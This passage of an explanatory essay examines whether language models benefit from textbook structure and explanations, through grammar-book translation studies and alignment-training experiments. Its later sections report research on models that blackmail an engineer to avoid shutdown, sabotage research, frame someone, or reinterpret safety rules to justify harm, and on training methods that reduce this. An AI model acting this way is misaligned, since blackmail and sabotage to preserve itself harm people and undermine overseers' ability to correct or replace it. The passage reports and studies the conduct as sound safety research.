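The model could use earlier text to predict later text only within the same document, so when the sections were separate, it never had to use one section to understand the next. Keeping the books whole raised the average by about 1 point, and joining unrelated sections did not, so greater length alone can't explain the gain. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also scored 0.86 points higher with whole textbooks than with joined sections.

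This is the best available evidence that a network can use the structure of a textbook as well as its content. But the effect is small and uneven. More than a fifth of the total gain over separate sections came from one test of school arithmetic, and without it the average gain would be about 0.8 points. Tao and colleagues also trained only one model for each arrangement, so they don't know how much the scores would vary by chance.

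They attribute the gain partly to the planned order of the sections, but their comparisons don't establish this. Joining sections from different books destroys the order and mixes the subjects, so the model may benefit from having related text nearby, in any order. Shuffling the sections within each book would separate the two explanations, as shuffling the lines within a conversation did for speech to children.

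## Explanations, guided steps and stated reasons

Textbooks give rules and reasons as well as examples, and teachers often guide pupils through a task step by step. One sentence of explanation can settle cases that dozens of examples would leave open. A machine benefits only if it can apply the explanation, and language models' ability to do so varies greatly with the kind of task.

### One grammar book

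Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has virtually no written texts, according to *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026), but it does have a 500-page grammar. In *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models material from this grammar in the prompt and asked them to translate. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) recount the scores for translation into Kalamang, using chrF, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference. The first system scored 45.8, and a linguist who did the same task scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, later scored 59.1, so models seemed able to learn a language from a description of it.

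But a grammar book also contains example sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, split the Kalamang book into about 18,000 words of examples and 81,000 words of explanation, then gave each part to a smaller Gemini model. They scored the results with chrF++, a version of the measure that also takes account of word order:

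| In the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the language | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples as the book prints them | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples in a tidier format, with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |

(A gloss gives the meaning and grammatical role of each part of a sentence.)

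Aycock and colleagues report that the explanations raised scores by 0.7 points in one translation direction and lowered them by 0.3 in the other. These figures compare the whole book with the better set of examples in each direction. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples as printed. The explanations alone scored up to 8 points below the examples alone, and almost 12 below the whole book.

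The explanations beat an empty prompt by a wide margin, but they also contain many Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues found that a prompt's score depended closely on how many of the test's words appeared in it, and that this accounted for the whole book's small lead. A bare word list did better than the explanations in both directions. However, the tidied examples scored only 26.6 into Kalamang without their glosses, so either the glosses' word-by-word translations or their grammatical labels were useful.

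For Nepali and Guarani, which were already in the models' training data, a grammar book could make translation worse. Gemini scored 26.6 when translating into Guarani with no help, 25.8 with the book's examples, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with the explanations alone.

Grammatical information helped more with questions about grammar. In one test, the model had to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and a version with its words swapped or shuffled. In another, it had to write glosses. The best prompt for both combined the book's examples with a short list of the language's features, such as its word order. On the first test, this prompt beat the examples alone by up to 3 percentage points and the whole book by up to 8. On the second, the model got 46.1 per cent of the word parts right with this prompt, compared with 45.4 with the examples, 40.1 with the whole book and 21.0 with the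 explanations. The model could therefore use a short summary of the grammar, though it gained little from it, and the book's own explanations did not help even on these tests.

Aycock and colleagues suggest that models differ from people in this respect, because people usually learn to solve problems faster from worked examples with explanations than by discovery. The Kalamang book is a poor test of that idea because its author wrote it to describe the language to other linguists, and a human beginner might not get far with it either.

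### Newer models and new subjects

Shaw and colleagues repeated the Kalamang test with GPT-4.1, a later and stronger model. It scored 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with parallel sentences and 58.2 with both. Adding the grammar to the sentences raised the score by 1.5 points, about half the margin of error.

They also tested whether explanations become useful when the examples don't cover the subject. Kanuri, spoken by about 9.7 million people around Lake Chad, has a 373-page grammar with 2,001 example sentences. The researchers had native speakers translate new sentences into Kanuri, some about medicine and humanitarian aid, which the grammar hardly covers. GPT-4.1 had a dictionary or glossary in every case. On the humanitarian sentences, it scored 23.4 with the whole grammar and 24.3 with only its example sentences. On the more general sentences, it scored 17.7 with the whole grammar and 19.2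 with only the examples.

A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri used the same grammar and dictionary to translate 102 of the general sentences, and scored 19.3. Shaw and colleagues conclude that a grammar is a poor source for translation, for people and models alike. One person's attempt is limited evidence, but it weakens the case that a human would have succeeded where the model failed.

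An experiment with invented languages offers more support for explanations. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, enciphered French and Latin so that the words looked new but the grammar stayed regular. They gave GPT-4o-mini a dictionary and either extracts from a matching grammar book or only the example translations from those extracts. Many of the test words did not appear in the examples, so the model had to apply a rule, for instance to form an irregular plural. It learned something from the explanations, but less as the grammar became more complex. Fine-tuning on worked solutions for French-based languages helped considerably with similar grammar, but the improvement carried over poorly to the Latin-based languages.

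These test items were at most a sentence long, and the extracts covered exactly the grammar they required. But relevance alone is not enough. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) selected only the grammar passages that applied to each Manchu sentence, and more detailed explanations still improved results only slightly.

### Rules arranged as steps

A teacher will often work through a case with a pupil who knows a rule but can't apply it. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reasoning over Grammar* with Xibe, spoken by about 30,000 people in China, and Chintang, spoken by about 5,000 in Nepal. One prompt contained the dictionary entries and grammar rules needed to translate a sentence. The other arranged the same rules as steps. Each step described a word or a link between words, gave the rule that applied, and left a blank for the model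 to fill in with the meaning so far. The last step produced the whole translation.

The steps improved the translations of every model except the smallest, which had mixed results. Another language model scored how well each translation kept the meaning, from 0 to 100. On Chintang, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 rose from 43 to 65, and Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 33 to 52. The gains on Xibe were smaller, about 4 and 5 points.

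Pei and colleagues describe the two prompts as containing the same linguistic information. However, the steps spelled out which word belonged with which, based on an expert's analysis of that particular sentence, while a reader given a list of rules has to work this out. Some of the gain may therefore come from the analysis rather than the arrangement in steps. A translator who meets a new sentence won't have such an analysis unless a program can produce it.

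The researchers then trained models to write the steps themselves. They had a language model fill in the blanks, fine-tuned on the completed steps, and followed this with reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored as follows on Chintang:

| How the model learned | Judge's score |
|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 24.4 |
| Rules arranged as steps in the prompt, no training | 45.6 |
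| Fine-tuning on translations only | 28.7 |
| Fine-tuning on steps and translations | 26.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 25.6 |

On other measures, training with the steps often did better than training on translations alone, but no trained model came close to the untrained model with expert steps in its prompt. After a few hundred training updates, the models reproduced the format of the steps fluently but still linked the wrong words and chose the wrong senses.

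### A guided step that models complete and then ignore

The Chintang steps gave the model information it lacked. Teachers also use guided steps that direct the pupil's attention without adding information. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested such a step on models that were acting as teachers.

In their task, a learner moves down a network of circles and collects the points in each one. The learner knows only some of the connections and takes the best route it knows. The teacher sees the full network and the learner's route, and may reveal one connection. Suppose the learner passes through circles worth 2, 1 and 1 points, for a total of 4, although the second circle also connects to a circle worth 3. The learner evidently doesn't know about that connection, or it would have used it. Revealing it raises the total to 6.

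When teaching, some people reason about what the learner knows, while others just reveal a connection between valuable circles. In an earlier experiment with people, the researchers asked teachers to mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know before making each choice. People who practised with this step taught better, even on later networks without it.

A dozen language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, went through the same procedure. They practised on 15 networks and were then tested on five where choosing by points gave bad results. The models carried out the marking step properly and mostly picked connections that the learner was unlikely to know, but their later choices did not reliably improve. Some models did worse after practising with a step, especially one that had them mark the most valuable connections, and some were already doing worse during practice.

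The step may have had little to add. In a first experiment without it, most of the models already taught nearly as well as a perfect reasoner, whereas people had split into a stronger and a weaker group. Reminding people to think about the learner can lift the weaker group, but it can't do much for a model that already chooses as though it had done so. That doesn't explain why some models got worse. Harootonian and colleagues suggest that a model may treat the step as a separate task rather than as preparation for the choice that follows. This resembles the case of the models that could identify an impossible statistic when asked but still relied on it in a discussion.

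### Reasons for good conduct

Evidence in favour of explanations comes mostly from a different kind of task, training a model to behave well. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models. The main measure was the average rate of misconduct over three tests, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average was 22 per cent.

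Researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses in which it did nothing wrong. Misconduct fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to respect established rules. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only the responses without wrongdoing. These responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas the earlier ones often just ignored the opportunity for misconduct. Training on the best set of these responses reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 per cent.

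A set of dialogues totalling only 3 million tokens did equally well, although it looked much less like the tests. In these dialogues, Claude advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, so Claude itself had no opportunity to do wrong. The model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour than models trained on the imitation tests.

In the last and most important stage of producing the advice, Claude reread each dialogue alongside the relevant part of its constitution, the document that sets out the character Anthropic wants it to have, and rewrote the response to fit. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training at all. The content of the responses therefore made the difference, and training on dialogues about ethical dilemmas was not enough. But the rewriting could change the advice as well as the reasons for it,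 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

The fall from 15 to 3 per cent has a similar weakness. The first set seems to have consisted of responses that the model would have given anyway, and a network learns little from those. If a model already behaves well 78 per cent of the time, an example of good behaviour adds only −log 0.78, or about 0.25, to the loss. A passage of ethical reasoning that the model would write once in a hundred times adds 4.6. The second set may have taught more partly because it was less expected. Consistent with this explanation, Kutasov and colleagues mention that misconduct fell further when they put an instruction to be ruthless in front of well-behaved responses during training. This is inoculation prompting in reverse, since the instruction makes the good response more surprising.

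### Principles first, demonstrations second

Demonstrations alone often don't show a learner what to do in a new situation. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) address this by explaining the principles first. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave. After pretraining, the researchers train the model on varied generated documents that discuss its spec and the reasons for it. They then fine-tune it on demonstrations.

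In their clearest experiment, the demonstrations were conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone with these tastes might value affordable things, or American things, or might simply like those cheeses. The researchers wrote a spec for each of the first two explanations and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

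Bayes' rule reproduces this pattern. Suppose a learner considers three possibilities: the assistant values affordability, it values American things, or it has no particular preference. Under the first two, it always picks cream cheese. Under the third, it does so half the time. Documents about affordability raise the prior for the first possibility, say from 5 to 30 per cent, and the learner then sees five choices of cream cheese:

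| What the learner has seen | Affordable | American | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| Demonstrations only | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 81% | 14% | 5% |

The demonstrations rule out having no preference, and the documents can distinguish between the other two possibilities, which the demonstrations can't do. A network doesn't have to calculate anything like this, but the example shows why using both kinds of material can achieve more than using either alone.

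Li and colleagues then tested the method on scenarios in which a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced. Their spec explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations, with no emails or tools.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
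|---|---|---|
| None of the additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The documents also cut the number of demonstrations required by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of demonstration. This figure does not include the 41 million tokens of documents. On Qwen3, the advantage disappeared with enough demonstrations that included written reasoning, because both methods then brought misconduct close to zero.

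The order of training differed between the two experiments. One of the researchers explained in a discussion of *Model spec midtraining* on the forum LessWrong that the cheese models were trained on the documents before they learned to act as assistants, which is the intended order. The Qwen models in the misconduct tests were already finished assistants. Documents can therefore still have an effect after assistant training, though the experiments don't show whether the effect would have been larger before it.

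### Why the same kind of help works in one place and fails in another

The cases differ in task, in stage of training and in the amount of text:

| Explanation | How the model received it | Amount | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang grammar | In the prompt | 81,000 words, once | Almost none beyond the examples |
| Analysis of Chintang sentences | In the prompt | One analysis per sentence | Large for most models |
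| The same kind of analysis | Fine-tuning | About 1,800 sentences | Small and inconsistent |
| Ethical reasoning in responses | Fine-tuning | About 30 million tokens | Misconduct 3% instead of 15% |
| Principles in a spec | Midtraining | 41 million tokens | Large when demonstrations followed |

The amount of text probably matters. The Qwen models trained on several hundred times as much material about a few principles as the Kalamang book contains about a whole language. Networks also seem able to use a fact only after training on it in many forms. But quantity can't be the main reason, because a single analysis in the prompt was enough for a Chintang sentence.

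A better explanation is what the model could already do. To translate Kalamang from its grammar, a model has to combine unfamiliar rules correctly, and any mistake ends up in the translation. Claude already knew the reasons against blackmail, since it wrote the ethical reasoning in the training data when given an instruction a few sentences long. Fine-tuning made it reason this way without the instruction, which is much easier than teaching it to reason about something it doesn't understand. The models in the Chintang experiment couldn't produce a correct analysis before training, so they learned only the form of one.

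### Understood reasons or more relevant text

Stating a reason also adds text on the relevant subject, which might help by itself. Li and colleagues tested this with three specs that shared the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one instead added more detailed rules to match the length of the second. They trained on the same number of tokens for each spec. Adding reasons and adding detailed rules both reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on reasons.

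Reasons did have an advantage against one fault, which was reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 per cent of cases when trained on the bare rules, 12 per cent with the detailed rules and 2 per cent with the reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. A learner that understood a rule's purpose should find the rule harder to twist, so this is the best evidence that reasons have an effect that other text of the same length doesn't.

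OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports contrary results. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, and another copy on the same number in which they behave badly. The documents included the systems' reasons for their choices. These two copies, and a third trained without such documents, then had the same further training in mathematics, code and reasoning. On questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good behaviour did best and the one trained on bad behaviour did worst. In more realistic conversations, the first two copies mostly scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the third. As agents, all three did about equally well on average.

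If reading about bad behaviour helps as much as reading about good behaviour, the benefit can't come from accepting the reasons in the text. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject more prominent to the model. But the experiment differs from Li and colleagues' in important ways, because its documents described fictional AI systems instead of principles for the model itself, and no demonstrations of good conduct followed. In the cheese experiment, the content of the documents clearly mattered, because the two copies differed in nothing else.

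Varied training can help even without reasons. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary safety exercises and varied the background instructions. The model then improved slightly but reliably faster on the misconduct tests. They also found that fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misconduct. They wrote many of these stories to show a character's inner reasoning, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

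Another test of understanding is to compare what a model can recite with what it does. In Anthropic's experiments, models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised it, but more training text could have improved both recall and behaviour. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they had not fully accepted the description as applying to themselves.

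Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar gap in Gemini 3 Flash. Early versions could list the intended traits after reading documents about them, but did not reliably show them in conversation. In the final versions, demonstrations improved the results on all four kinds of alignment test, and documents improved most of them. The team also wrote examples to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Because the examples all had asking in common, the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". A pupil would have understood that the examples were about vague requests.

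All three companies were reporting on methods they might use in their own products, mostly with tests they had chosen or built. Anthropic has a particular interest in the answer because its constitution relies more on explained values than on fixed rules, and Li and colleagues' work came from its fellowship programme. OpenAI had hoped the method would work, so its disappointing result is somewhat easier to trust. Google DeepMind's result gives Anthropic's approach some support from a competitor, but its team copied much of the procedure and thanked Chloe Li for comments, so it is not a fully independent check. Li and colleagues used open models from other companies and released their code, so outsiders can repeat the comparison between reasons and detailed rules.
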